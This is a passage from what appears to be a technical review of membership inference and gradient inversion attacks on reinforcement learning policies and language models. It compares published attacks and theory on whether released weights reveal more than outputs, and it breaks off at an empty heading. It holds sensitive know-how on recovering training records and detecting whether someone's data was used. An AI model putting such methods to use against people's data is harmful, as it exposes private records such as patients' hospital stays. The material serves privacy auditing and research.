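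Recovering a whole transition is harder. The gradient of a Q-network's squared error is

$$\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a), \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ affect the gradient only through the single number $y$, so many combinations of the two give exactly the same gradient. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) narrows the options by penalising unlikely states, impossible rewards and next states that don't fit a learned model of the environment. The attacker learns what is plausible from a sample equal to 0.3% of the training data. He and Anle tested the attack on online and offline training.

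Larger batches seriously limited the attack. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the error in the reconstructed states was about 250 times larger with ten transitions in a batch than with one, although still small. For the video game Pong, whose states are images, the attack often produced unusable noise when a batch had more than three transitions. Training commonly uses batches of dozens or hundreds. Adding noise to the shared gradients also stopped the attack, but it harmed the policy. In Hopper, noise with a variance of 0.01 cut the share of correctly recovered actions to 10%, compared with 81% at the lowest noise level tested, and reduced the policy's total reward from 95.5 to 35.

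An attacker who downloads the finished policy is in a much weaker position than one who sees the gradients shared during training. They can calculate the gradient a candidate record would produce on the final weights, but they have no gradient from training to compare it with. The fact that records can be reconstructed from shared gradients is therefore not evidence that the same records can be recovered from released weights.

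### What "white-box" means

Researchers use the term "white-box" for several of these levels. *PrivAttack* (2020) describes its attack on reinforcement learning agents as white-box, although the attacker "has only query access to the trained policy". A year later, Gomrokchi and colleagues gave their attacker very similar access and called it black-box. Liu and colleagues call their main setting white-box because the auditor has the released model, but their method uses token probabilities and no gradients. Their "grey-box" setting differs mainly in the auditor's data, which consists of public questions instead of labelled ones from the same source.

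Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) includes knowledge of the training data in its general definition of a white-box attack, which would leave the attacker no membership to infer. NIST classes someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data as a grey-box attacker, which would cover everyone who downloads open weights. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for limited access to internals, including hidden activations and log-probabilities.

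It is much safer to classify a result by the signals that the attack used:

| Work | Its own label | Signals used |
|---|---|---|
| *PrivAttack* | White-box | Actions |
| Gomrokchi and colleagues | Black-box | Actions |
| Liu and colleagues | White-box | Token probabilities before and after RLVR, and whether answers are correct |
| Taub and colleagues | White-box | Activations and gradients |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) similarly argues that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results of an audit. Anyone with the weights can also run a membership inference attack that uses only actions or probabilities, so if that attack succeeds, the risk remains after release. If it fails, that is little reassurance, because an attack that reads gradients or activations might still succeed.

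## What attacks achieve by watching behaviour

Inspecting a policy's weights is worthwhile only if it beats attacks that use behaviour alone. Three early works measured such attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning and reported best accuracies of about 80% to 98%. Those figures are probably much too high as a baseline for membership inference, because the experiments allowed the attacker to succeed by recognising where the data came from, without detecting whether a particular trajectory was in the training data.

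### Matching trajectories to agents

*PrivAttack*, a short workshop paper, treated membership inference as a matching problem. It targeted agents learning to move a simulated body, which was the one-legged Hopper, a two-legged half cheetah or a humanoid. The agents trained with DDPG or SAC, two off-policy methods, on experience they collected as they learned, so the private records were their own trajectories.

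The attacker had the same simulator as the target but did not know its random seed. They trained between 2 and 20 shadow agents, each from a different seed, and kept the trajectories each agent trained on and those it produced after training. They then randomly paired training trajectories with post-training ones, labelling a pair "matched" if both came from the same agent and "mismatched" otherwise. They trained a classifier on up to 10,000 labelled pairs to tell the two kinds apart. To attack the target, they paired a training trajectory with one the finished policy had produced, and the classifier estimated the probability of a match.

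The classifier was right 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 44% to 55% for random guessing. Longer trajectories generally improved accuracy, by up to 8% for SAC on Hopper, but on the half cheetah accuracy fell by 5%.

Gomrokchi and colleagues, much the same team, then applied the attack to offline training in work first released in 2021 and published in *IEEE Access* in 2023. A DDPG policy collected the data, and the target learned from that data using batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). BCQ first models which actions the collecting policy took in each state, then chooses the one with the highest estimated value from among similar actions.

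Gomrokchi and colleagues also changed the pairs so that both trajectories began from the same state, because the starting state strongly affects everything that follows. They dropped the states and rewards and kept only the actions, trimming long sequences and padding short ones by repeating the last action. The classifier judged one pair at a time in *individual* mode and a batch of pairs together, usually 50, in *collective* mode.

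| Task | Maximum episode length | Accuracy, individual | Accuracy, collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 steps | 67% | 72% |
| Hopper | 500 steps | 84% | 97% |
| Half cheetah | 10 steps | 55% | 65% |
| Half cheetah | 200 steps | 81% | 96% |
| Ant (four-legged) | 10 steps | 62% | 88% |
| Ant (four-legged) | 200 steps | 79% | 98% |

The abstract reports accuracy above 84% in individual mode and above 97% in collective mode across the three tasks. The detailed results are a little weaker, since only Hopper reached 84% in individual mode, with an error of ±11 percentage points over five runs.

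Larger batches made the collective attack more accurate, but with small batches it was less accurate than the attack on a single trajectory. With episodes of up to 100 steps, this happened at five or fewer trajectories for Hopper, ten or fewer for Ant and fewer than 25 for the half cheetah. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute this to the two attacks using different neural networks. An attacker with three hospital stays from one patient would probably do better to test each stay separately and combine the scores.

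The effect of episode length is harder to interpret. Gomrokchi and colleagues argue that longer episodes produce a better policy, whose behaviour is more predictably related to its training data. But longer episodes also give the classifier more actions to compare. Because the experiment changed both the policy and the number of actions, it doesn't show that better policies leak more.

The shuffling test has a similar problem. In all three tasks, the attack lost much of its accuracy after training on randomly assembled trajectories, and Gomrokchi and colleagues concluded that the policy's behaviour preserves the correlations over time in its training data. That may be right, but the attack may instead have been comparing gaits, which is impossible when the actions are out of order. A running robot repeats its gait, and every trajectory from the same collecting policy shows much the same one,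 whether or not the target trained on it.

### Membership or a familiar source

If a developer deletes one of an agent's trajectories before the agent learns from it, that trajectory is a non-member. But it still shows how the agent moves, so the *PrivAttack* classifier would probably match it to the agent. The experiment couldn't have detected this error, because every mismatched pair came from two different agents.

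Offline training makes a fairer test easy, since the same policy can collect both member and non-member trajectories. Gomrokchi and colleagues used trajectories that the model had not trained on as non-members, but they do not make clear whether the same policy collected both sets.

In *ORL-Auditor*, Linkang Du, Min Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the earlier attack more fairly. They split each dataset at random, trained policies on each half, and used the other half as the non-members. They kept the attack's pairing method, classifier and settings. The attack's accuracy on new pairs fell to between 45% and 48%, slightly worse than guessing. For BCQ on Ant, which both teams tested, it was 45%, compared with up to 79% in the original experiment. Du and colleagues suggest that policies trained on two halves of one dataset behave too much alike.

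This is the best evidence that the original attack mostly recognised the source of the data. It isn't conclusive, because the classifier was right only about 50% of the time even on the pairs it had trained on. A neural network can usually memorise at least some of its training examples, so this one may not have trained properly, and a better attack might still find a weak signal.

Even taken at face value, the early results would rarely support an accusation about one record. Neither *PrivAttack* nor Gomrokchi and colleagues reports a TPR at an FPR of 1% or 0.1%. The best individual attack on Hopper has a precision of 92% and a TPR of 75%, which imply an FPR of about 6.5% if half the pairs were matched. If only 1% of candidates were members, about one in ten of the trajectories it flagged would be a member. The collective attack on Hopper has an implied FPR of about 3%, so at the same 1%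 rate about a quarter of its positive decisions would be correct. It also needs 50 trajectories for each decision.

### Auditing a dataset with ORL-Auditor

ORL-Auditor addresses a data owner's problem. An institution suspects that someone trained a policy on its dataset without permission. It has the full dataset but no simulator in which to collect more, and it can only submit states to the suspect policy and see the actions. The audit works like this:

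1. The owner trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ on the dataset by reducing the Bellman error, using the value of the next recorded action in place of the highest value. The owner also trains shadow policies on the same dataset, 15 by default, each from a different random seed.
2. For each trajectory, the owner submits the recorded states to every shadow policy and to the suspect. The critic values the action that each policy chooses. This gives one list of values per policy, $Q(s_1,\pi(s_1)), \dots, Q(s_T,\pi(s_T))$.
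3. The owner averages the shadow policies' lists and measures how far each policy's list is from that average. The default measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of values into the other.
4. Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers, decides whether the suspect's distance $d_s$ is unusual. It calculates

$$G = \frac{|d_s - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d},$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. If $G$ is above a cutoff, the owner concludes that the suspect did not train on the trajectory. Otherwise the owner concludes that it did.

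With 15 shadow policies and a significance level of 1%, the cutoff for $G$ is about 2.7. If the distances average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the owner accuses a suspect at 0.06, whose $G$ is 1, but not one at 0.10, whose $G$ is 5.

The test therefore assumes that a policy used the data unless the evidence shows otherwise. Du and colleagues describe the 1% level as giving the auditor 99% confidence in the judgments, but it limits only the chance of clearing a policy that did use the data. It doesn't limit false accusations, and a stricter level makes them more likely because a policy must then be further from the average to be cleared. In one of their tests, the share of policies correctly cleared fell by more than 10% when the level was tightened to 0.1% and below.

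Du and colleagues' audit still had a true positive rate (TPR) of 95% to nearly 100% across 12 combinations of three simulated tasks and four training methods. The methods included BCQ and behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. For each task, they used five datasets, each collected by a different agent, and trained 30 policies on every dataset with each method. Fifteen of the policies trained on the audited dataset served as shadow policies. The other 15 were the positive test cases, and the 120 trained on the other four datasets were the negative ones.

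The false positive rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the twelfth, a simulated two-legged walker trained with TD3PlusBC, it was 11.7%, although the abstract reports less than 2.88%. Those policies had learned their task badly, so their behaviour probably carried few traces of the dataset. The error also varied greatly between datasets, so a few unlucky pairs of datasets may account for most of the false positives.

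Du and colleagues also audited policies trained on public half-cheetah datasets from Google and DeepMind. With the default distance, the TPR was at least 97% and there were no false accusations. But these datasets were very easy to tell apart. A policy cloned from the expert data scored about 12,600 on the running task, and one cloned from random movements scored about zero.

The innocent policies had all trained on a different dataset, so the results do not show whether the audit detects individual trajectories. Testing that would require policies trained on the audited dataset with a single trajectory left out.

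An experiment on defences suggests that the audit mostly doesn't depend on the policy having been trained on the trajectory being tested. Du and colleagues divided the training data into five parts and trained a separate sub-policy on each. When the auditor submitted states from a training trajectory, only sub-policies that had not been trained on that trajectory were used to respond. The audit still flagged over 99% of the trajectories in the three main tasks, but only 52% to 93% on the half cheetah.

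This helps an owner who alleges wholesale copying, and the verdicts were formally correct because the whole ensemble had trained on the data. But the sub-policies that produced the outputs could not have memorised the trajectory, so the audit must have detected something that the dataset's trajectories have in common. Du and colleagues similarly explain that the critic learns general features of the dataset rather than individual samples. A hospital could therefore wrongly accuse a company that trained on another hospital's records, if both hospitals followed the same treatment protocol.

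The suspect can also hide by adding noise to its actions. For actions scaled from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made little difference, but a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the TPR considerably and reduced the performance of some policies by up to 25%. An attacker with the weights could bypass the noise.

### What later tests changed

Later researchers have chosen fairer non-members and reported error rates in a more useful form. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* did both, and still found that attacks using only the robots' actions detected almost perfectly which whole demonstrations were in the training data. However, those robots were trained by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning.

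*Leaky Students* includes a test for language models whose token probabilities the attacker cannot see. The attacker gives the model a problem and its reference answer, samples eight responses, and compares their words with the predictions of eight reference models. Eight responses gave better detection than one on all 15 models tested. The extra responses add evidence about a single record, so the test does not need other members of the training set, unlike the collective attack of Gomrokchi and colleagues. The test would work on a treatment policy only if the policy chose its doses partly at random.

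*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) explicitly tests where training data came from. It looks for triggered behaviours that reveal whether a developer used private retrieved documents in reinforcement learning, and it gives each policy one score. The test covered 100 separately trained policies for each of two datasets, and half of each 100 had been trained on such documents. The AUC was about 0.76 on both datasets. At an FPR of up to 10%, the audit detected 67% of the policies trained on private documents for one dataset and 60% for the other. Each dataset had only 50 policies that were not trained on private documents, which is too few to test a much lower FPR.

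There is also some evidence that single training trajectories can be detected even when the trajectories left out of training come from the same source. *TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on a dataset, then retrained them from scratch without some of the trajectories. The same collecting policy had produced the removed and remaining trajectories. An audit adapted from ORL-Auditor flagged 75% to 81% of the remaining trajectories, depending on the task, and on average no more than 3.7% of the removed ones.

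That is much better than the matching attack did on split datasets. But the auditor in *TrajDeleter* fine-tunes copies of a policy known to have trained on the trajectory, and reads the value function of the policy under test. Someone who can only watch the policy act has neither that starting policy nor the value function.

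## Whether weights reveal more than outputs in theory

An attacker who can read a policy's weights can run every attack available to someone who sees only its outputs, but researchers disagree about whether the weights make a better attack possible. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who knows the model's loss on the right records gains nothing from the weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) replied in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that ordinary training breaks one of those assumptions. Both papers analysed supervised learning, where the model is trained to match a fixed answer for each record.

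### When the loss is enough

The 2019 argument has three premises:

1. The records come independently from one population, and a separate coin flip, with probability $\lambda$ of inclusion, decides whether each one is a member.
2. Training is random, so the same members can lead to different weights $\theta$.
3. The probability of ending with weights $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta, z_i)\big)$, where the sum runs over the members and $\ell(\theta, z_i)$ is the loss on record $z_i$.

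The temperature $T$ controls how random the training is. At a low temperature, nearly all the probability falls on weights whose total loss is close to the minimum.

The first two premises are enough for a general formula. If the attacker knows which other records are members, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $z$ is one too:

$$P(\text{member}) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p(\theta \mid z \text{ included})}{p(\theta \mid z \text{ left out})} + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

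The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts log-odds into a probability. An attacker who doesn't know the other members averages this probability over the possible sets of other members. The formula holds for any random training method.

The third premise makes the ratio simple. Including $z$ multiplies the unnormalised probability of $\theta$ by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/T}$, and the terms for all the other records cancel. What remains is

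$$\log\frac{p(\theta \mid z \text{ included})}{p(\theta \mid z \text{ left out})} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T},$$

where $\tau(z)$ is the typical loss on $z$ among models that did not train on it. This is a "soft minimum", which gives more weight to the models with a low loss. If two such models are equally likely and have losses of 0.5 and 3, then at $T=1$ the typical loss is about 1.11, although the plain average is 1.75.

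Suppose a policy learned to copy clinicians' doses, and its loss on a recorded dose is minus the log of the probability it assigns to that dose. Models that never trained on the record have a typical loss of 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 30%. The target's loss is 0.2, which corresponds to 82%. At $T=1$ the score is $(1.2 - 0.2)/T = 1$, and with even prior odds the probability of membership is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. If only 1% of candidates are members, that probability falls to 2.7%. A higher $T$ means more random training, which protects the record by shrinking the score. At $T=0.25$, the same two losses give a membership probability of 98% with even prior odds.

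The attacker can do this calculation without reading the weights, using the target's loss on the record and an estimate of $\tau(z)$, which can come from reference models. For a policy, the theorem implies that reading the weights gives the attacker no advantage over seeing the action probabilities, but it doesn't show that seeing only the chosen actions is enough.

The attacker may also need the loss on more than one record. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, note that the average over the other records' membership depends on the target model, because some combinations of members explain the model better than others. Under the third premise, the model affects this average through its losses, so in principle the attacker could still get everything from queries. Lassila and colleagues found the exact average infeasible to compute,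 so they approximated it.

Jebreel and colleagues cite the theorem as one reason to study only attacks without weight access. But Sablayrolles and colleagues themselves tried a score that checks whether the target's weights differ from a reference model's in the direction that a training step on the candidate would have moved them. On a simple model that distinguished trucks from boats, trained and tested with 400 images, this score was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a plain loss threshold. This is consistent with the theorem, since a plain threshold ignores how $\tau(z)$ varies between records. The score doesn't work on neural networks, because two networks can behave identically and have very different weights.

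### Why ordinary training changes the answer

Suri and colleagues accept the general formula but reject the third premise. An algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics can produce the exponential distribution by adding carefully scaled noise and shrinking its steps towards zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds no such noise, and its steps remain substantial. Its randomness comes from which records fall into each batch.

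The difference depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the current weights. Under the exponential distribution, the weights from repeated training runs would scatter widely in flat directions, where moving them barely changes the loss, and only a little in steep ones. But under the formula that Suri and colleagues use for SGD, with small steps and no regularisation, the scatter is roughly equal in all directions. A shift in a flat direction can therefore be good evidence of what the model trained on, even though it hardly affects the total loss.

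In a hypothetical model with a single weight, training without the candidate would settle around 2.00 and training with it around 2.10. Individual runs scatter around those values in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the released weight is 2.08, it is closer to the second value, and with even prior odds the probability of membership is about 77%.

A real attacker knows neither of the two settling points, but can estimate the distance to each from gradients and the inverse Hessian. Leaving out regularisation, this produces two terms:

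$$I_1 = \frac{1}{n}\big\|H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z)\big\|^2, \qquad I_2 = 2\,\big(H^{-1}\nabla L_0(w)\big)^{\top}\big(H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the released weights, $n$ is the number of training records and $L_0$ is the total loss on the other members divided by $n$. Multiplying a record's gradient by $H^{-1}$ adjusts it for curvature, which gives an estimate of how far the record would move the weights. $I_1$ measures the size of the candidate's effect on the weights, and $I_2$ measures whether the other members push the weights in the same direction or the opposite one.

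At the end of training, the pulls of all the members should roughly cancel. If the candidate is a member, the other members must therefore pull against it with equal strength, which makes $I_2$ about $-2I_1$ and the sum of the two terms about $-I_1$. If the candidate is not a member, the others cancel among themselves, $I_2$ is near zero, and the sum is about $+I_1$. The *inverse Hessian attack* uses this difference in its score,

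$$\frac{\ell(w,z)}{1+\mu} - \frac{I_1 + I_2}{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is the momentum, the share of each step carried into the next. Oddly, the loss enters with a plus sign, so on its own a higher loss would suggest membership. Suri and colleagues argue, without a rigorous proof, that the other terms normally outweigh it and that low-loss records still score as likelier members.

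This theorem has strong assumptions too. Training must have settled around one minimum, the loss must be roughly quadratic there, and removing one record must leave the Hessian and the minimum loss unchanged. Suri and colleagues also leave open how much better the best attack with weights is than the best attack without them.

### How the inverse Hessian attack performed

Suri and colleagues tested the attack on small classifiers. They compared it with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, using 127 reference models for each target:

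| Dataset | AUC, LiRA | AUC, inverse Hessian | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd (odd or even digits) | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

The gain on Purchase-100 is large, especially at the low false-positive rate. On FashionMNIST the difference in AUC is smaller than the variation between models. On MNIST-Odd, LiRA had the higher AUC. This fits the theory poorly, because Suri and colleagues chose that task, a logistic regression with squared error, as one likely to satisfy the quadratic assumption.

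The attack also has a big advantage that has nothing to do with the weights. It assumes that the attacker knows every training record except the candidate, since $I_2$ needs the gradient of all the others. Suri and colleagues measured how much this matters on a smaller version of Purchase-100, where LiRA had an AUC of 0.743 and a TPR of 2.79% at a 0.1% FPR:

| Share of other training records known | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
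|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
| 60% | 0.638 | 0.86% |
| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |

When a tenth of the records were missing, the attack lost most of its true positives at the strict threshold. This is expected from the cancellation argument, because one record's effect is tiny compared with the combined effect of the missing ones. The term that relies on the other records, $I_2$, also matters most. On the same data, it had an AUC of 0.704 alone, compared with 0.591 for $I_1$ alone and 0.779 for the two together.

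Suri and colleagues gave the same extra knowledge to two attacks that use only losses, to separate its effect from that of the weights. One reached an AUC of 0.737 and the other, a version of LiRA, reached 0.633. They conclude that the advantage comes mainly from the weights. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary LiRA scored 0.767 in the same comparison without the extra knowledge. Extra knowledge can't hurt an attack that uses it well, so the two loss-based attacks were probably far from the best possible.

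There is better evidence that the weights contain different information from the outputs. With thresholds that wrongly flagged about 30% of non-members, LiRA detected 65% of a sample of members and the inverse Hessian attack detected 64%. If the two attacks were independent, their results would match on about 54% of members. They matched on only 44%, so each attack detected many members that the other missed.

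Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, independently tested the inverse Hessian attack on fine-tuned image classifiers. LiRA was stronger in most settings, but the inverse Hessian attack was stronger on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images, when the training data contained many examples of each class. Most attacks weakened as the training set grew, but the inverse Hessian attack became much stronger on PatchCamelyon, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its access to all the other training records.

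A second theory gives a different reason why weights might reveal more. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, start from a result about certain classifiers that label all their training records correctly. With further training, the direction of their weights approaches that of a weighted sum of gradients from the training records:

$$\theta = \sum_i c_i\, g_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0,$$

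where $g_i$ is the gradient of the margin by which record $i$'s correct label beats its nearest rival. The attacker takes a pool of candidates that contains the training data and solves for the coefficients $c_i$. Members should get large ones, although in theory only those with the smallest margins do.

On CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs, LiRA identified 7.59% of members at a 0.01% FPR when the attacker knew how the target was trained, and *ImpMIA* identified 3.67%. When the attacker didn't know the training settings or the share of members, and the attacker's pool of images included some from another source, LiRA fell to 2.27% and *ImpMIA* reached 5.32%. Access to the weights made up for missing knowledge about training, which helps an outsider who has downloaded a model. But the attacker still needs a pool containing a good part of the training data.

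A sufficiently accurate membership test on the weights could also reveal whole training records. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, prove this for an attacker who designs the data distribution and can list every possible record. The attacker tests them all and keeps those that the test flags. If the false-positive rate is low enough, the records kept are real training records. That rate would have to be on the order of one in 100 billion for 3,070 records, the number of patients in the sepsis study, and a failure probability of around 1%. No experiment described here comes close to measuring a rate that low.

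### Which premises hold for a policy

Neither Sablayrolles and colleagues nor Suri and colleagues extended their theorem to reinforcement learning. No published result shows how far their arguments carry over, so this has to be inferred from how the algorithms work.

The general formula carries over if the records are the data that came from outside, such as patients' stays or a list of prompts. Everything that training generates for itself then counts as part of its randomness. The difficulty is the third premise, which needs one fixed loss for each record:

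| Training method | What it fits | Fixed loss for each record? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The recorded action | Yes |
| DPO | The recorded ranking of two answers | Yes |
| Q-learning on recorded data | The reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state | Only while the target is frozen |
| Actor trained against a critic | The action that the critic values most in the recorded state | No, it changes with the critic |
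| RLVR | The model's own answers to the recorded prompt | No |

For the first two methods, the 2019 argument is about as good as it is for classifiers, and the objection about SGD applies equally.

In Q-learning, the target for a transition changes during training because it includes the network's own estimate for the next day. Suppose the reward on day three is zero and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the best estimate for day four is 0.5, training pulls the day-three value towards 0.495. If that estimate later rises to 0.8, training on the same record pulls the value towards 0.792. The final Bellman error reflects only the final target. Most implementations also treat the target as a constant when they calculate each update, so the updates don't follow the gradient of any single total loss that could go into the exponential.

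Many algorithms freeze the target for a while, and the premise might hold approximately while it is frozen. But the record also influenced the earlier networks that set the target. A complete test would have to include that influence, which the final loss on the record doesn't isolate.

An actor trained only to maximise the critic has the loss $-Q(s,\pi(s))$, which contains the recorded state but not the recorded action. The recorded action, even one the policy learns to avoid, therefore affects the actor only through the critic, as do the reward and the next state. Some offline methods add a loss term for copying the recorded action, which brings them closer to behaviour cloning.

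Without such a term, membership can even raise the loss. If a patient died after a particular dose, training on that record may make the policy less likely to choose it. Suppose the typical loss on the recorded dose is 1.2 and training on the record raises it to 2.2. The 2019 score is then $-1$, which at even prior odds gives a 27% probability of membership, even though training on the record caused the higher loss. An attacker could correct for this by using reference policies to learn how training changes the loss for each kind of record, but the theorem no longer shows whether that correction also requires the weights.

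**Self-generated data.** In RLVR, the attacker has a prompt and no fixed answer on which to measure the loss. Liu and colleagues compare the two kinds of update directly. Supervised fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of one recorded answer, whereas in GRPO each token of a sampled answer gets a push proportional to

$$\hat{A} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right).$$

The first term is the advantage. The second, weighted by $\beta$, pulls the model back towards its pre-RL checkpoint, which assigns the token probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues therefore look for changes in how often the model succeeds and how far its behaviour has drifted from the checkpoint's. The attack in *Leaky Students* samples fresh answers because the attacker can't see the ones used in training.

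The 2019 derivation compares including a record with leaving it out, while keeping every other record the same. This condition may also fail when a policy collects its own experience, because removing one early transition can change the next version of the policy and all the data collected afterwards. Purely offline training avoids this problem.

Days from one hospital stay usually enter the training data together, which violates the assumption that a separate coin flip decides whether each record is included, unless a record is defined as all of one patient's data. Lassila and colleagues studied a related problem in networks that classify each point in a graph using its neighbours as additional input. They proved that the best membership score also includes how much the candidate changes its neighbours' losses. A Q-network doesn't take neighbouring days as input when it values a dose, but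 its training targets still link them. By analogy, an attacker should probably examine the Bellman errors across the whole stay, not only on the day in question.

These problems also affect the reply by Suri and colleagues. Their theorem assumes that SGD has settled around the minimum of a fixed loss, which may never happen when a policy's training target keeps moving. An attacker who has only the actor also can't calculate the gradient that trained it, because that gradient depends on the critic. The inverse Hessian attack therefore applies most directly to policies trained by behaviour cloning.

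Computation would not rule out the attack on a small policy. A network the size of the sepsis policy has about 73,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 5.3 billion entries and takes up roughly 21 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The bigger obstacle is that the attacker must know the other training records. A hospital that contributed a few of several thousand patients doesn't have the rest, but the developer does, so the method suits an internal audit much better than an outside accusation. Suri and colleagues also present it mainly as an auditing tool.

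For most reinforcement learning, theory doesn't rule out that weights reveal more about membership than the loss does, but it doesn't establish how much more. Any gain has to be measured in experiments, including attacks that use gradients and activations.

### Releasing the actor without the critic

One comparison needs none of these premises. An attacker who has both the actor and the critic can ignore the critic and run any attack that works on the actor alone. If both networks come from the same training run, the best possible attacks must therefore satisfy

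$$\text{advantage}(\text{actor}) \le \text{advantage}(\text{actor and critic}).$$

The same holds for the best TPR at any fixed FPR. For the same reason, a differential privacy guarantee that covers both networks also covers the actor alone. The argument also applies to each lower level of access, from weights to action probabilities to actions.

Weights can reveal much more than outputs. Suppose training on one patient's record raises a critic's value for 200 mg from 0.50 to 0.55, while the next-best dose stays at 0.40. A policy that picks the highest-valued dose recommends 200 mg either way, so its recommendation reveals nothing about the record, but the critic's value has changed. If the next-best dose had a value of 0.52, the record would have switched the recommendation to 200 mg, and someone who saw only the recommendations could have noticed.

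Withholding the critic therefore can't strengthen the best possible attack, but it may not weaken it much, because a separate actor trained on the same states may retain most of the evidence in its own weights. A particular attack can still do worse with both networks than with the actor alone, for instance if the attacker has too few reference models to learn which of the extra signals matter.

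## Attacks that read gradients, activations and value estimates

Theory does not settle how much an attacker gains by reading a network's internals, so the answer has to come from experiments. Most experiments have studied image classifiers and language models, where gradients have helped some attacks considerably and others hardly at all. There is less evidence for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and most of it concerns value estimates.

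### Feeding a network's internals to a classifier

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, started from the fact that training pushes the gradient of the loss on the training records towards zero. A network with millions of weights can fit individual records closely. A member's gradient may therefore differ from a non-member's even when the network's predictions for the two are similar.

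For each candidate, the attacker does the following:

1. Run the network on the record and save every layer's activations, the output and the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights.
3. Pass each of these, along with the correct label, through its own small network. A final network combines the results into one number, the estimated probability of membership.

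The attacker trains these small networks on records whose membership they already know. For CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the attacker knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and 5,000 non-members. That is a lot of prior knowledge, but the attack also worked with less. Against AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack's accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 73.2% when the attacker knew 10,000 members and 2,000 non-members.

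The main results are accuracies on an even mix of members and non-members:

| Data and target network | Output only | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 74.2% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 62.2% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 67.7% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Texas100 (hospital discharges) | 63.0% | 63.3% | 68.3% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 67.6% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

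Activations added almost nothing to the attack's accuracy. Nasr and colleagues explain that the early layers detect simple features that are much the same in any picture, and that whatever the last layers reveal also appears in the output. Gradients added 1 to 7 percentage points. The gain for DenseNet is somewhat uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives the accuracy of the output-only attack on DenseNet as 54.5%, not 67.7%.

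DenseNet and ResNet had similar gaps between training and test accuracy, but gradients helped the attack much more against DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to DenseNet's size, since it has 25.6 million weights and ResNet has 1.7 million. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design.

On AlexNet, the last layer's gradient did nearly all the work. It reached 75.1% alone, and adding the gradients and activations of every other layer raised that by less than 0.1 points. In a classifier, this gradient has a simple form:

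$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = (p - y)\,h^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $y$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and $h$ is the activations that enter the layer. Anyone with the output, the label and those activations could calculate it. Some of the advantage of gradients may therefore come from giving the attacker's classifier the same information in a more convenient form.

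Nasr and colleagues also tested an attacker who had snapshots of a network from before and after fine-tuning. The attacker distinguished fine-tuning records from non-members 67% to 72% of the time, and from records used in the first stage of training 58% to 64% of the time. Someone who has both a language model and its pre-RL checkpoint is in a similar position, except that both stages in this test used supervised training.

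### Average gains and confident accusations

An accuracy of 74% instead of 68% could come from slightly better guesses about everyone, which would be little help in showing that a particular person's data was used for training. Carlini and colleagues checked this with the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. Adding it raised the AUC of both a plain threshold attack and LiRA, but at low false-positive rates it gave no improvement over the model's outputs alone.

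This does not quite refute Nasr and colleagues, because their classifier took each layer's gradient as input, while a norm discards the gradient's direction. But their headline results are accuracies, which don't show whether the fuller gradient helps at a strict threshold. The inverse Hessian attack did beat LiRA at a strict threshold on one dataset, though its attacker knew every training record except the one being tested.

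### Disturbing the input or the weights

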